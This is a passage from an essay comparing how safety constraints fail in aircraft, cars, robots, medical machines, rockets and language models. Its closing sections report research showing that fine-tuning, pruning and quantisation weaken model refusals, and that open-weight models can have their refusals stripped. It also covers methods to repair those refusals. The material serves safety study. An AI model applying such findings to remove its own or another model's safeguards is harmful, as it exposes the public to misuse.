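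Deterrence is much weaker for copied software. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, strips out its refusals and runs it at home is close to untraceable, and no fine is large enough to deter them when the chance of being caught is nearly zero. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, argues that many proposals for regulating advanced AI ignore how hard it is to build safely. Product rules such as the machinery regulation take effect when a company sells a product or puts it to use, but a developer can lose control of a dangerous model, or a thief can copy it, before then.

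Holders of this view reply that much of the law they rely on applies before a machine is used. A factory has to assess an altered robot arm before using it, and a drone pilot needs permission before take-off. An AI company that runs its model on its own computers can also limit access, by watching how customers use the model and closing accounts.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider this kind of monitoring far easier than training a model to refuse, because an analyst can judge an account by hundreds of requests. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to a criminal, and criminals are three times as likely as other users to send a certain sort of request. One such request raises the odds that an account belongs to a criminal to only about 3 in 10,000. Ten of them, if each is independent evidence, raise the odds to about six to one, since 3<sup>10</sup> is 59,049. A model that judges each request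 on its own cannot combine the evidence in this way.

They would require everyone who hosts a model for others, including an open-weight one, to monitor and report misuse. They also suggest judging a model's release by the risk it adds beyond what people can already do. By that measure, a study they took part in found little added risk from open models that search for software flaws, but substantial added risk from models that make sexual images of people without their consent.

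None of this constrains someone with a private copy. For that case, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on defences outside the model, such as email scanners, and accept that these place a heavy burden on everyone else. They think developers should bear part of that burden but that no legal tool exists to make them do so. Once a model's weights are published, its developer may be the only party the authorities can still find.

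## Damage: whether a broken machine always has a safe state

A machine with a broken part may have less than a second to respond, and what happens next depends on whether it can reach a safe state in time. A factory arm usually can, because it only has to stop. An airliner's safe state is standing on a runway, which may be an hour away, so it has to keep flying with whatever still works until it lands.

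Damage is a problem for both engineering views. A weak link protects people only if the machine is harmless once it stops working, and a separate safety device still has to do something when its own sensors fail. In 2008 and 2009, sensor faults led to accidents on two Airbus A330s. In one, the computers withdrew a protection that the pilots turned out to need, and in the other they applied the same protection when it wasn't needed.

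### Air France 447

Air France flight 447 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board.

A wing produces lift only while air flows smoothly over it. If the angle at which it meets the air, called the angle of attack, is too steep, the flow breaks up and the aircraft stalls. On an A330, the pilots' sidesticks send signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. In the ordinary mode, called normal law, the computers keep the angle of attack below the stalling point even if a pilot pulls the stick all the way back.

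The computers get the airspeed from three sets of sensors. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French air accident investigators, the computers normally use the middle of the three values. If one value strays too far from the others, they ignore it and average the remaining two. If those two disagree, the computers reject both and switch to alternate law, a mode without stall protection. They also switch if the measured airspeed falls by more than 30 knots in one second.

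This kind of voting works when one sensor fails, but here a single cause affected all of them. BEA concluded that ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air. A blocked probe can give a speed that is far too low. In one of BEA's examples, the reading drops from 272 knots to 97.

The autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft went into alternate law. The pilot at the controls raised the nose, and in less than a minute the aircraft was outside the range in which it could fly safely. It hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the speed readings became wrong, falling at almost 11,000 feet a minute with both engines working normally.

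The captain's display showed false speeds for 29 seconds, and the co-pilot's for at most 61 seconds. But the aircraft stayed in alternate law until the end of the flight, so the constraint was gone for more than four minutes.

Alternate law still has a stall warning, a recorded voice followed by a cricket sound. But when all the measured speeds are below 60 knots, the system treats the angle of attack as invalid and the warning stops. Designers added this rule to prevent false alarms, since the sensors need enough airflow to measure the angle. During the stall, the measured speed repeatedly fell below 60 knots. Lowering the nose, the correct response, brought the readings back into the valid range and restarted the warning. At least twice, the pilot responded by raising the nose again, and the warning stopped. BEA thinks recovery was doubtless already impossible by the time the captain got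 back to the cockpit, about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected.

The loss of the protection did not make the crash inevitable. Earlier crews had met iced probes without straying far from their flight paths, so the manufacturer, the airline and the authorities had considered the risk under control. BEA's list of causes is mostly about the crew, who never used the procedure for unreliable airspeed and never recognised the stall. But the design relied on the pilots to take over when the protection was lost, and the two co-pilots had no training in flying the aircraft by hand at high altitude and no clear message on their screens that the speeds disagreed.

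### Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008 a Qantas A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data units began to send out brief false values. Two minutes later the flight computers pushed the nose down, as they would to prevent a stall. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling. Less than three minutes later the computers pushed the nose down again, more gently. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian investigators' report, states that at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured.

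To guard against false values, the computers normally averaged the angles of attack from the first two units and used the third as a check. If one of the first two suddenly disagreed with the others, the computers used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds and then returned to live data. *AF447*, a pilots' forum post that reproduces ATSB text, describes how false values got past this defence. One lasted less than a second, and another was present when the 1.2 seconds ran out, so the computers treated it as real. Averaging a false 50 degrees with a true 2, for example, would give 26, while an A330 in cruise normally flies at 2 or 3. According to the same post, two protections then reacted together. One moved the elevators, which pitch the aircraft up or down, by four degrees and the other by six.

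*A333, en-route, West of Learmonth Australia, 2008*, an online summary that quotes the investigators, explains that Airbus introduced the flaw when it redesigned this part of the software to fix a problem found in flight testing. The reviews and simulations of the time did not reveal it.

The fault in the unit was as hard to find as the one in the software. The ATSB found that the same unit had probably produced the same kind of false data in September 2006. Technicians had tested it, found nothing wrong and returned it to service. After the 2008 accident, much longer tests with heat, vibration and electromagnetic interference also revealed no fault. The investigators concluded that the unit had probably attached the label of one measurement to the value of another, but could not establish why. Many faults of this kind disappear after a restart.

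Airbus first gave pilots a new procedure for shutting down a unit that behaved like this. In December 2008 another Qantas crew used the procedure to switch off a faulty unit's air data 28 seconds after the fault began, and the aircraft flew on without upset. Airbus then rewrote the software so that false data from any one unit could not have this effect.

### Which error to risk

The same stall protection dropped out on the Air France flight and acted on false data on the Qantas flight. Making one of these errors rarer tends to make the other more common. If the computers had switched off the protection at the first odd value, the Qantas passengers would not have been thrown from their seats, but many other flights would have lost their stall protection over a trivial fault.

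A rough rule describes the choice. Let q be the probability that suspicious data are false, F the harm if the protection acts on false data, s the probability that the machine will need the protection before it returns, and D the harm if it is missing then. Withdrawing the protection is better if

q·F > s·D

For a factory arm, F is a needless stop and a few lost castings, so the arm should respond to any doubtful signal as if a person were there. A nearby safe state keeps the harm from one of the two errors small. For an aircraft in flight, either error can kill, so the designer has to estimate all four quantities.

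The Air France accident suggests that s is easy to underestimate. With the probes iced, q was close to 1, so it was reasonable to stop relying on the speed readings. But the ice also disconnected the autopilot, corrupted the speed displays and startled the crew, all of which made a stall more likely just as the protection disappeared.

The failure rate in the Qantas case appeared acceptable. The investigators judged that the flaw could hardly have led to anything worse than it did, which put it in a class of failure that the rules allow up to about once in ten million flight hours. This was the only known case in more than 28 million hours. But a rate estimated from a single event is uncertain, and at 95 per cent confidence the true rate could be as high as one in six million hours, which would exceed the limit.

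### The A320 recall

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Cancún to Newark when its nose dropped without any command from the pilots. BEA's notice, *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, reports that the dive lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and that it probably happened while control was passing between two of the computers that move the elevators and ailerons. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four cabin crew had minor injuries, according to the American investigators' preliminary findings in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*.

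Airbus attributed the event to "intense solar radiation", according to Astronomy's *Did solar radiation ground 6,000 planes?* A fast particle from space can strike a chip and change a stored 0 to a 1, or a 1 to a 0. In a 16-bit number, flipping a single high bit can turn 3 into 16,387. This does no permanent damage, but the computer keeps using the wrong number.

Aircraft designers have long known about this problem, and *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) lists their usual defences. Error-correcting memory repairs most changes but does not cover numbers inside the processor. The main protection is voting among several computers. Software can also help, as it did on the A380's landing gear, which Daniels worked on. The program kept three copies of every critical value, one with all its digits inverted, and used two good copies to repair a bad one.

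Airbus found that L104, a recent version of the computer's software, was vulnerable. On 28 November it told airlines to go back to the previous version, and European and American regulators issued emergency directives the same day. About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected. Most needed only a simple update from the cockpit, but about 1,000 older ones needed more, according to Kammel and Philip (2025), in *Airbus Warns A320 Fleet Needs Software Fix After Incident*. Within days fewer than 100 aircraft were left to modify, FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* reported.

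Investigators have not yet settled the cause. According to the American preliminary report of 29 January, republished on the blog Adam Report (2026), they examined the computers at the manufacturer, Thales, in France. Airbus's own assessment had identified the software's design as a possible contributor. In May 2026, with the investigation still open, Daniels suggested, calling it a guess, that L104 may have added functions that the other computer channels did not cross-check.

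The role of the sun is also uncertain. ATSB could not determine whether a particle strike triggered the 2008 Qantas accident, and it called such strikes a continuing risk to airborne equipment. SIDC's *Single event upset*, from a Belgian solar research centre, therefore draws too sharp a contrast when it attributes the Qantas accident to internal software and hardware and the A320 event to radiation from outside. A strong solar flare mentioned in the same discussion erupted on 11 November, nearly two weeks after the JetBlue flight, so it cannot have caused that event.

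Whatever the trigger was, the fix was to change the software, because nobody can keep particles away from a cruising aircraft. The old version had run on the same computers in the same radiation. The update, which presumably had some other purpose, had made undamaged hardware less able to withstand damage.

### A car that pulled over

A car can reach a safe state much more easily than an aircraft can, but it may have several to choose from, and choosing the wrong one can be worse than choosing none. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard but ran over her before stopping. It then began to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about six metres at up to roughly seven miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

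Cruise's engineers had designed its driverless cars to pull over after certain collisions, because a car standing in a traffic lane can cause another crash. Engineers call a stable stop that lowers the chance of a further crash a minimal risk condition. According to Cruise's recall notice to the American road safety regulator, which covered 950 cars, the software classified the impact as a side collision and so directed the car to leave the lane, when it should have kept the car where it was.

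Exponent, an engineering consultancy working for the lawyers Cruise had hired to investigate, found a second misjudgement. One side camera showed the woman's legs from the moment of impact until the final stop, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify them as part of a person or keep track of them. Exponent noted that an attentive human driver would have known that some impact had occurred and would not have driven on without checking.

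The four quantities in the rule above also apply here. On a city street, stopping needlessly blocks a lane and may cause a low-speed rear-end collision, while moving needlessly can kill someone under the car. If the software cannot tell whether anyone is there, the car risks less harm by standing still, as a factory arm would. On a motorway at night, standing still might be more dangerous, so no single response suits every road. Cruise changed the software to keep the car stationary in more kinds of collision, and estimated that without the change a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

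California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the collision, partly because of how the company had described it. Cruise later admitted that it had left the dragging out of a report to the federal regulator, and paid a $500,000 fine. Without accurate reports from operators, regulators cannot correct faulty safety responses.

### Robots that need power to stand

A two-legged robot has no safe state while it is standing. Its feet are small and its center of mass is high, so it stays upright only because its motors make small corrections many times a second. If the power fails, the joints go slack and the robot falls.

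The speed of such a fall follows from the conservation of energy. Treat the robot as a stiff, uniform pole of height L that topples about its feet. Its centre of gravity drops by L/2, and the top hits the floor at

v = √(3gL)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a robot 1.7 metres tall, this is about 7 metres a second, or 25 kilometres an hour. That is about 28 times the speed limit for small, weak robots in the new industrial standard. A real robot would probably crumple at the knees first, which lowers the speed but not the weight that lands on whoever is beside it.

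The general rules for emergency stops fit such a machine badly. They require the designer to cut the power, either immediately or after a controlled halt. The second option can work for a two-legged robot if it kneels or sits down before the power goes off. But the stop is then briefly fail-active instead of fail-safe, because the motors, balance sensors and computer have to keep working for a second or two after something has gone wrong. If the fault is in a leg motor or the balance sensor, the robot may fall anyway.

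The powered stop that some robot arms use is also hard to apply to balancing robots. These robots always sway slightly, so a monitor that cuts the power at any movement would repeatedly make them fall.

In 2025 the international standards body ISO began drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots "with actively controlled stability". These robots need continuous control to stay upright, and they include robots that balance on wheels. In the meantime, the surest protection has been to keep people away from these robots. Digit, a two-legged warehouse robot made by Agility Robotics, did its first commercial work in an area closed to people. This goes back to fencing robots off, and it gives up much of the reason for building a robot shaped to work among people.

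### Carrying on while damaged

If stopping is dangerous or repair is impossible, a machine can keep working with its remaining parts. A shoulder motor on the Mars rover Opportunity began to stall in November 2005, and its operators worked around the fault for years by changing the voltage and how the arm folded. Researchers want robots to find such workarounds themselves.

The best-known early success was *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2015), by Antoine Cully and colleagues. Before a six-legged robot went to work, a computer simulated thousands of ways for it to walk and recorded how fast each one was. After the researchers damaged its legs, the robot tried a promising gait, measured its speed, and used the result to revise the predictions for similar gaits. It usually found a workable gait within two minutes, without diagnosing the damage. The method was judged by how well the robot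 walked, so it restored the ability to walk but did not address any safety limit. It also required the robot to experiment while damaged, which is less acceptable in a kitchen than in a laboratory.

*Moving On, Even When You're Broken* (Briscoe-Martinez, Gautam and colleagues, February 2026) describes DEFT, a system for robot arms with seven joints. A faulty joint may turn less far, turn more slowly or lock completely. DEFT describes the damage by each joint's lowest and highest angle and speed. A diffusion model, a type of AI also used to generate pictures, refines a random path in 25 steps. At every step, the program clips values to the damaged joints' limits and resets the path's start and end points to where they should be.

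In simulations with one to seven damaged joints, DEFT produced a valid path for free movements 99.6 per cent of the time, against 42.4 per cent for a standard planner. When the hand had to move level and in a straight line, as in pushing a drawer, the rates were 46.4 and 30.9 per cent. On a real arm whose joint limits the researchers had reduced, DEFT succeeded in all ten attempts at putting an object in a drawer and all ten at wiping a whiteboard.

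DEFT does restore one kind of limit, since it keeps each joint within what the damage allows. The cutting-off step seems to be mostly responsible for this. In simulation, a version without the damage information obeyed the joint limits almost as well, within about one or two percentage points, though it did worse at the tasks on the real arm. The cutting-off step is a short, checkable rule around a learned model, which fits the second view's recommendation. But the rule depends on the accuracy of four numbers for each joint, which someone has to supply. Briscoe-Martinez and colleagues leave real-time fault detection to future work. Their scores do not measure the arm's stopping distance or whether a person is in its way.

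*CAPABLE* (Khoshnazar, Dehghani Tezerjani and colleagues, October 2026) addresses the first of these gaps. It starts with a trained model that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into arm movements, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. A smaller controller compares what each joint was told to do over the last 16 steps with what it did, and estimates how much each joint can still contribute. It then adds a correction to the model's command, limited to a tenth of the largest command. The controller isn't told which joint is faulty or how.

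The researchers trained the controller, CAPABLE, on locked joints but left out one joint's failures to test whether the skill would carry over. Over 28 simulated tasks with that joint locked, the success rate rose from 24.8 per cent for the original model to 59.3 per cent with CAPABLE. With a healthy arm it hardly changed, at 90.8 per cent against 91.4. The researchers then repeated the training with each of six joints left out in turn, on eight tasks. In all six cases, CAPABLE beat a controller of the same size that processed the arm's history as a whole.

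They also tested five kinds of fault that had not occurred in training. The table shows the success rates when the fault was in the joint that the 28-task training left out.

| Fault | Original model, % | Comparison controller, % | CAPABLE, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked throughout (as in training) | 24.8 | 41.9 | 59.3 |
| Locks during the task | 50.4 | 61.5 | 72.4 |
| Joint resists fast movement | 45.8 | 55.6 | 67.8 |
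| More friction | 40.6 | 51.8 | 64.2 |
| Weakened motor | 44.2 | 64.1 | 62.3 |
| Reduced range of movement | 32.7 | 54.7 | 48.2 |

CAPABLE did better on three of the five new kinds of fault. On a real arm with joints locked by software, it succeeded in 24 of 30 attempts, and the comparison controller succeeded in 13.

Khoshnazar and colleagues report whether the arm finished the task but give no safety measure. The arm failed about four times in ten with a locked joint that it had not encountered in training, and the results do not include what it hit or dropped when it failed. The cap on the correction limits how far the new controller can depart from the original model, but that model's commands assume an undamaged arm. The weak spot in the table, a weakened motor, is also important for safety because it lengthens stopping distances without stopping the work, as the cart's weakened brakes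 did.

Still, an estimate of what each joint can do is close to what a safety filter needs to correct its figures. The filter could not use CAPABLE's estimate directly, because it is a list of 64 numbers without individual meanings. But during training the system also learns to predict how far each joint will move, and engineers could compare a prediction of that kind with the filter's figures. The experiments do not test this. If the filter is not corrected, CAPABLE would let a robot work longer in a condition that the filter's figures do not reflect.

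### Paths that make a failure less harmful

*Failing Gracefully* (Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues, August 2026) starts from the opposite assumption, that some failures will come without warning and nothing can be done once they happen. The robot therefore has to limit the harm beforehand by the way it moves. For example, a robot carrying hot water past someone in a corridor could hold the bottle on the side away from them, so that if its gripper fails, the water lands on the floor.

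Their method gives each possible path a cost:

cost = motion + w · Σ P · S

For each moment on the path and each nearby object, P is the probability that a failure at that moment would harm the object, and S is how bad the harm would be. The weight w sets how much safety matters relative to a short, quick path. The program estimates P from how much the carried object overlaps the objects below it, seen from above.

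This resembles the Simplex design without the backup manoeuvre, since the robot favours positions from which doing nothing would be tolerable. It tries to stay near a safe state at all times, so it does not have to reach one after a failure.

The researchers tested the formula on one simulated task, in which an arm had to carry an object across a table and put it on top of another. They compared four paths with w set to 1. They ran each path 60 times, with a 25 per cent chance of the arm dropping the object in each run, and measured the harm.

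| Path | Motion cost | Predicted harm | Total cost | Observed harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.567 | 0.347 | 1.914 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 1.280 | 0.430 | 1.710 | 5.60 |
| 3 | 1.359 | 0.363 | 1.722 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.958 | 0.236 | 2.194 | 0.27 |

The formula correctly identified both the safest and the most harmful of the four paths. But a planner that minimised the total cost would have chosen path 2, the most harmful one, even though path 3 did about a fourteenth of the harm and its total cost was only 0.012 higher. With a slightly higher weight, above about 1.2, path 3 would have had a lower total cost than path 2. Path 4 has the lowest total cost only when w is above about 4.7. Whoever sets w therefore effectively decides which path the planner takes. With about 15 drops per path, chance may also explain part of the gap between predicted and observed harm.

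Of these methods, only this one measures harm to the surroundings. It does not restore any capability or constraint after a failure. So far it only scores paths that another program has produced, and it covers only dropped objects. Nguyen and colleagues leave other failures, and a planner that uses the scores, for later work. They assume the robot knows what every nearby object is and how much harm each would suffer. In the test, they set the severities by hand, at 10 for red objects and 2 for white ones.

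## Repurposing: whether a constraint carries over to a new body or job

A machine can lose a constraint while every part of it works as designed. A part's years of good service depend partly on its old setting, but engineers often treat them as evidence that the part itself is safe to reuse. In three accidents, people moved a part to a new machine or job without something that had kept it safe.

### Therac-25: an error that had only blown fuses

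The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a much stronger electron beam at a metal target, which absorbed most of the energy. A turntable put the right equipment in the beam's path, so the turntable's position had to match the strength of the beam.

The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had based two earlier machines, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20, on older accelerators that ran without a computer. Both machines kept the older accelerators' hardware interlocks. For the Therac-25, AECL adapted the Therac-6's software and borrowed routines from the Therac-20. But according to *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), it chose not to duplicate all the hardware protection and relied more on the software.

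In March 1986 an operator at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen. Because she was quick, the following happened:

1. One routine had already set the beam for X-rays, and it then spent about eight seconds setting the machine's magnets.
2. That routine should have watched for corrections throughout, but a programming error made it stop after the first magnet, so it missed hers.
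3. A different routine did pick up the correction and moved the turntable to the position for electrons.
4. The software checked that the cursor had reached the bottom of the screen, which it had, and allowed the treatment to begin.

The software did not check that the turntable's position matched the beam. The patient was prescribed 180 rads, but later simulations suggested that he received between 16,500 and 25,000 in less than a second, on a spot about a centimetre across. The screen showed an unexplained error code and a dose far below the prescribed one. The machine often stopped for trivial reasons, so the operator pressed the key to continue, and the beam hit the patient again as he was getting up. He died five months later.

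The Therac-20 contained the same error. At a radiotherapy school in Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses up to three times a week when new students used it, then ran for months without trouble. He found that the students' unusual ways of editing triggered the error. Independent circuits monitored the electron beam and kept it from turning on when the error occurred, so Leveson and Turner call the problem only a nuisance on the Therac-20.

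Let e be the chance that the software sets up a dangerous beam in any one treatment, and f the chance that the other protection fails to stop it. The chance of an overdose is

e × f

The Therac-20's protective circuits stopped almost all dangerous software errors from reaching patients, so its clean record was compatible with almost any rate of such errors. The Therac-25 left those circuits out, which exposed its patients to the full risk of the software error.

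AECL left software errors out of its 1983 safety analysis, reasoning that extensive testing had reduced them. The analysis put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the figure. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a quality of the whole system, so it does not transfer with the software to a new machine. After six overdoses among 11 machines, AECL added hardware that could cut off the beam independently of the software. Designers have only partly learned this lesson. In *The Therac-25*, a look back after 30 years, Leveson writes that where machines still have hardware backups, software often controls them.

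### Ariane 5: a number that grew too fast

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its launch sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to guidance software that engineers had kept from the Ariane 4.

Before launch, this software worked out which way was north and which way was down, on the assumption that the rocket was standing still. On the Ariane 4 it kept running for the first 40 seconds or so of flight. This saved time if controllers halted the countdown in its last seconds, because starting over took 45 minutes or more. Ariane crews had used the feature once, in 1989. The Ariane 5 was prepared for launch differently and did not need the feature, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

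The program calculated a value that depended on the rocket's horizontal speed and converted it to a 16-bit whole number, which can go no higher than 32,767. The engineers had identified seven variables that might be too large for such a conversion. They protected four but judged that the other three could never get too large, and left those unprotected partly to limit the computer's workload. They were right for the Ariane 4, but the Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times faster, and the value exceeded the limit about 37 seconds after the main engine started.

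The guidance unit then shut itself down, as its specification required after any such error. The backup unit, which ran the same software, had done so a twentieth of a second earlier. The main computer treated the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that did not exist. Air pressure tore the rocket apart. The self-destruct system, a separate safety device, then worked as designed.

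The shutdown rule was a fail-safe response that suited a random fault in one unit, because the other could take over. It did not suit an error in the software that both units shared, and a rocket in flight has no safe state to stop in. The Board recommended that sensors keep sending their best estimates.

Ariane 4's flight path had protected the guidance unit, though nobody had designed it to do so. The project partners agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the unit's specification. The tests on the unit were otherwise rigorous, but none simulated the new flight. When engineers tested the complete guidance system, they replaced the unit with a computer model. The Board found that including the real unit could have revealed the problem.

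### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had installed its own automated driving system in the car, a Volvo that came with collision warnings and automatic emergency braking. Both Volvo systems switched off whenever Uber's system was driving.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), states that Uber's system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 45 miles an hour. The system classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a cyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid her.

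Uber had designed the system not to brake hard when braking could only make a crash less severe. It relied on the person in the driver's seat to intervene, but she was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour.

A car travelling at 45 miles an hour needs about 29 metres to stop if it brakes hard, at 7 m/s². Uber's car was more than 100 metres away when its system first detected the woman. Even 1.2 seconds before impact, hard braking could have cut the speed to somewhere between 20 and 30 miles an hour, depending on how quickly the brakes responded.

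According to Streetsblog (2019), Uber told reporters that Volvo had designed its braking for a human driver and that it was not compatible with Uber's system at the time. Two systems that can both brake may interfere with each other, so it was reasonable to switch one off. But Uber did not replace everything it had disabled. After the crash, it made Volvo's warnings and emergency braking available while its own system was driving, which shows that engineers could fix the incompatibility.

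The NTSB gives the operator's distraction as the probable cause and lists Uber's poor safety culture among the contributing factors. It found that she would probably have had time to react if she had been paying attention. But people tend to stop watching a machine that usually works. Uber had recently cut the operators in each car from two to one, and it rarely checked the recordings of them. Volvo designed the braking system to back up a human driver, but Uber used the operator as the backup, without that braking system.

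Uber and AECL both knew they were doing without a protection, but the Ariane engineers did not know they had been relying on one. They needed a list of the conditions under which the guidance software was safe, which a list of the old rocket's safety devices would not have given them. The Board therefore wanted the specification of every critical device to state its limits.

### Harmless changes to trained models

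A trained constraint is stored in the same weights as the model's skills, so it seems to avoid this problem by moving with them. But developers usually fine-tune, prune or quantise a general model before using it, and all three change the weights.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning could weaken refusals even when nobody intended it. After they trained the open-weight model Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, the share of harmful requests it complied with rose from under 1 per cent to about 16 per cent. In 2024 Wei, Huang and colleagues found that about 3 per cent of the weights were critical for safety, and that removing them largely disabled refusals while leaving general ability mostly intact. Even with those weights frozen, fine-tuning could still weaken refusals by changing others.

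Measurements from 2026 are more varied. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, compressed six open-weight models, each in four ways. They gave every version the same 100 harmful requests and counted how many each compressed model answered that the original had refused.

| Model | 8-bit weights | 4-bit weights | 10% of weights removed | 20% of weights removed |
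|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 8 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 1 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Mistral-7B | 6 | 9 | 7 | 7 |

When Li and colleagues removed the smallest 20 per cent of the weights, Gemma-2-2B lost two refusals out of 100 requests and Llama-3.2-1B lost 14. With so few requests, the true rate of loss could plausibly be up to about 7 per cent for Gemma and anywhere from 8 to 22 per cent for Llama. The difference between these two models is therefore probably real, but many of the smaller differences could be chance. Size offers limited protection, as Mistral-7B lost more refusals than the much smaller Gemma in all four tests.

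Li and colleagues conclude that compression systematically weakens refusals, but their figures do not quite support this. They counted every request on which a model switched between refusing and answering. Across the six models at 20 per cent pruning, 44 refusals turned into answers and 40 answers into refusals. With 4-bit weights, 34 refusals turned into answers and 46 answers into refusals. Compression changed which requests the models refused but hardly changed the total number of refusals.

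Their method of counting refusals is also crude. A program marked a response as a refusal if it contained one of a few words or phrases, such as "sorry", "illegal" or "dangerous". Full instructions for something harmful would count as a refusal if they were followed by a warning that it is dangerous. In *Securing LLMs in the Wild*, by some of the same researchers (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), 4-bit weights raised the refusal rate of two models, lowered that of one and left three unchanged. But the researchers used only ten requests, and one of the unchanged models had 4-bit weights in both rounds.

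### Which goes first

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence of a net loss in *Aligned but Fragile*. They altered the open-weight model Llama-3-8B-Instruct in several ways, gave it harmful requests from a standard test set and used trained classifiers to judge its answers. They also measured its average accuracy on 11 ordinary tasks. In the table, activations are the numbers a model calculates on the way to its answer.

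| Change to the model | Harmful answers, HarmBench classifier, % | Harmful answers, Llama Guard classifier, % | Task accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7 | 8.3 | 67.8 |
| 4-bit weights | 21.0 | 18.3 | 65.3 |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 25.7 | 37.0 | 56.0 |
| Strongest random noise in the weights | 16.7 | 22.3 | 59.9 |
| Strongest random noise in the activations | 23.3 | 62.7 | 51.8 |

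With 4-bit weights, which many people use to run models on their own computers, the model's rate of safe answers fell from 89.3 to 79 per cent, a relative loss of about 12 per cent. Its accuracy fell by 2.5 points, a relative loss of about 4 per cent, so the constraint weakened about three times as much as the capability. Harmful answers doubled, but comparing that doubling with the 2.5-point drop in accuracy exaggerates the difference.

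Heavier damage does not always have this effect. With the strongest noise in the weights, the model lost about 12 per cent of its accuracy. It lost about 7 per cent of its safe answers by the HarmBench classifier and 15 per cent by the Llama Guard classifier, so whether safety or accuracy fell more depends on the classifier. With the strongest noise in the activations, the two classifiers disagreed by almost 40 points, perhaps because the answers had become hard to interpret.

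Wherever the constraint does fail first, the order is the reverse of the one that nuclear weapon designers build in. One reason is how engineers decide what to remove. Many pruning methods estimate how much a weight w matters from

|w · ∂L/∂w|

where L is the error on ordinary text. A weight that matters only when somebody asks for something harmful has almost no effect on that error, so it gets a low score and goes early. Li and colleagues used an even simpler rule, removing the smallest weights, which also takes no account of safety.

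Compression may weaken a constraint most on requests the original model only just refused. Suppose a model refuses whenever an internal score is above zero, and compression shifts every score at random, typically by 0.5. A request that scores 2 then has about a 1 in 30,000 chance of falling below zero, but one that scores 0.5 has a 1 in 6 chance. Some requests that scored just below zero will move above it and be refused for the first time, which would explain why Li and colleagues found changes in both directions.

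Testing habits probably matter just as much. A company that compresses a model checks that it still does its job and discards versions that don't, so the versions it releases have kept most of their capability but may have lost their constraints. If the company tested refusals as strictly as skills, it would discard the versions that had lost their constraints too. Whether constraints fail before skills therefore depends partly on what the company chooses to test, which is much easier to change than a physical property such as a metal's melting point.

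### Repairing a constraint after a change

Liu and colleagues also tried to make refusals withstand compression. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 100 further steps of safety training, which cut harmful answers with 4-bit weights from 21 to 9 per cent by the HarmBench classifier. They then added a second stage, which makes small random changes v to the weights θ, measures the safety error f on both sides and estimates the best direction from

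g = [f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv)] / 2β · v

where β sets the size of the change. Moving against g favours weights whose neighbours are also safe, so that a small shift does less harm. This stage made no difference to the 9 per cent, but it reduced harmful answers from 14.7 to 12.3 per cent when both weights and activations had four bits. Most of the improvement therefore came from ordinary safety training. That training cost about one point of task accuracy.

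*Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses quantisation to repair a model's safety constraints as it compresses the model. It first trains a simple classifier at each layer of the original model, before fine-tuning, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones by the layer's activations. It then chooses the quantisation settings, such as how to scale numbers before rounding them, to keep the activations for harmless requests as they were and push those for harmful requests further onto the harmful side of the classifier's boundary.

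The test model was Llama-2-7B-Chat, fine-tuned on Alpaca with 5 per cent malicious examples mixed in. Fine-tuning had raised its score on a harmfulness test to 40.38, and compressing it to 8 bits with the repair method lowered the score to 7.88. Accuracy on the new task fell by less than a point, from 47.97 to 47.23. The repair took about 40 minutes on one high-end consumer graphics card. The results show that compressing a model need not make it less safe, at least for models of up to nine billion weights, the largest tested.

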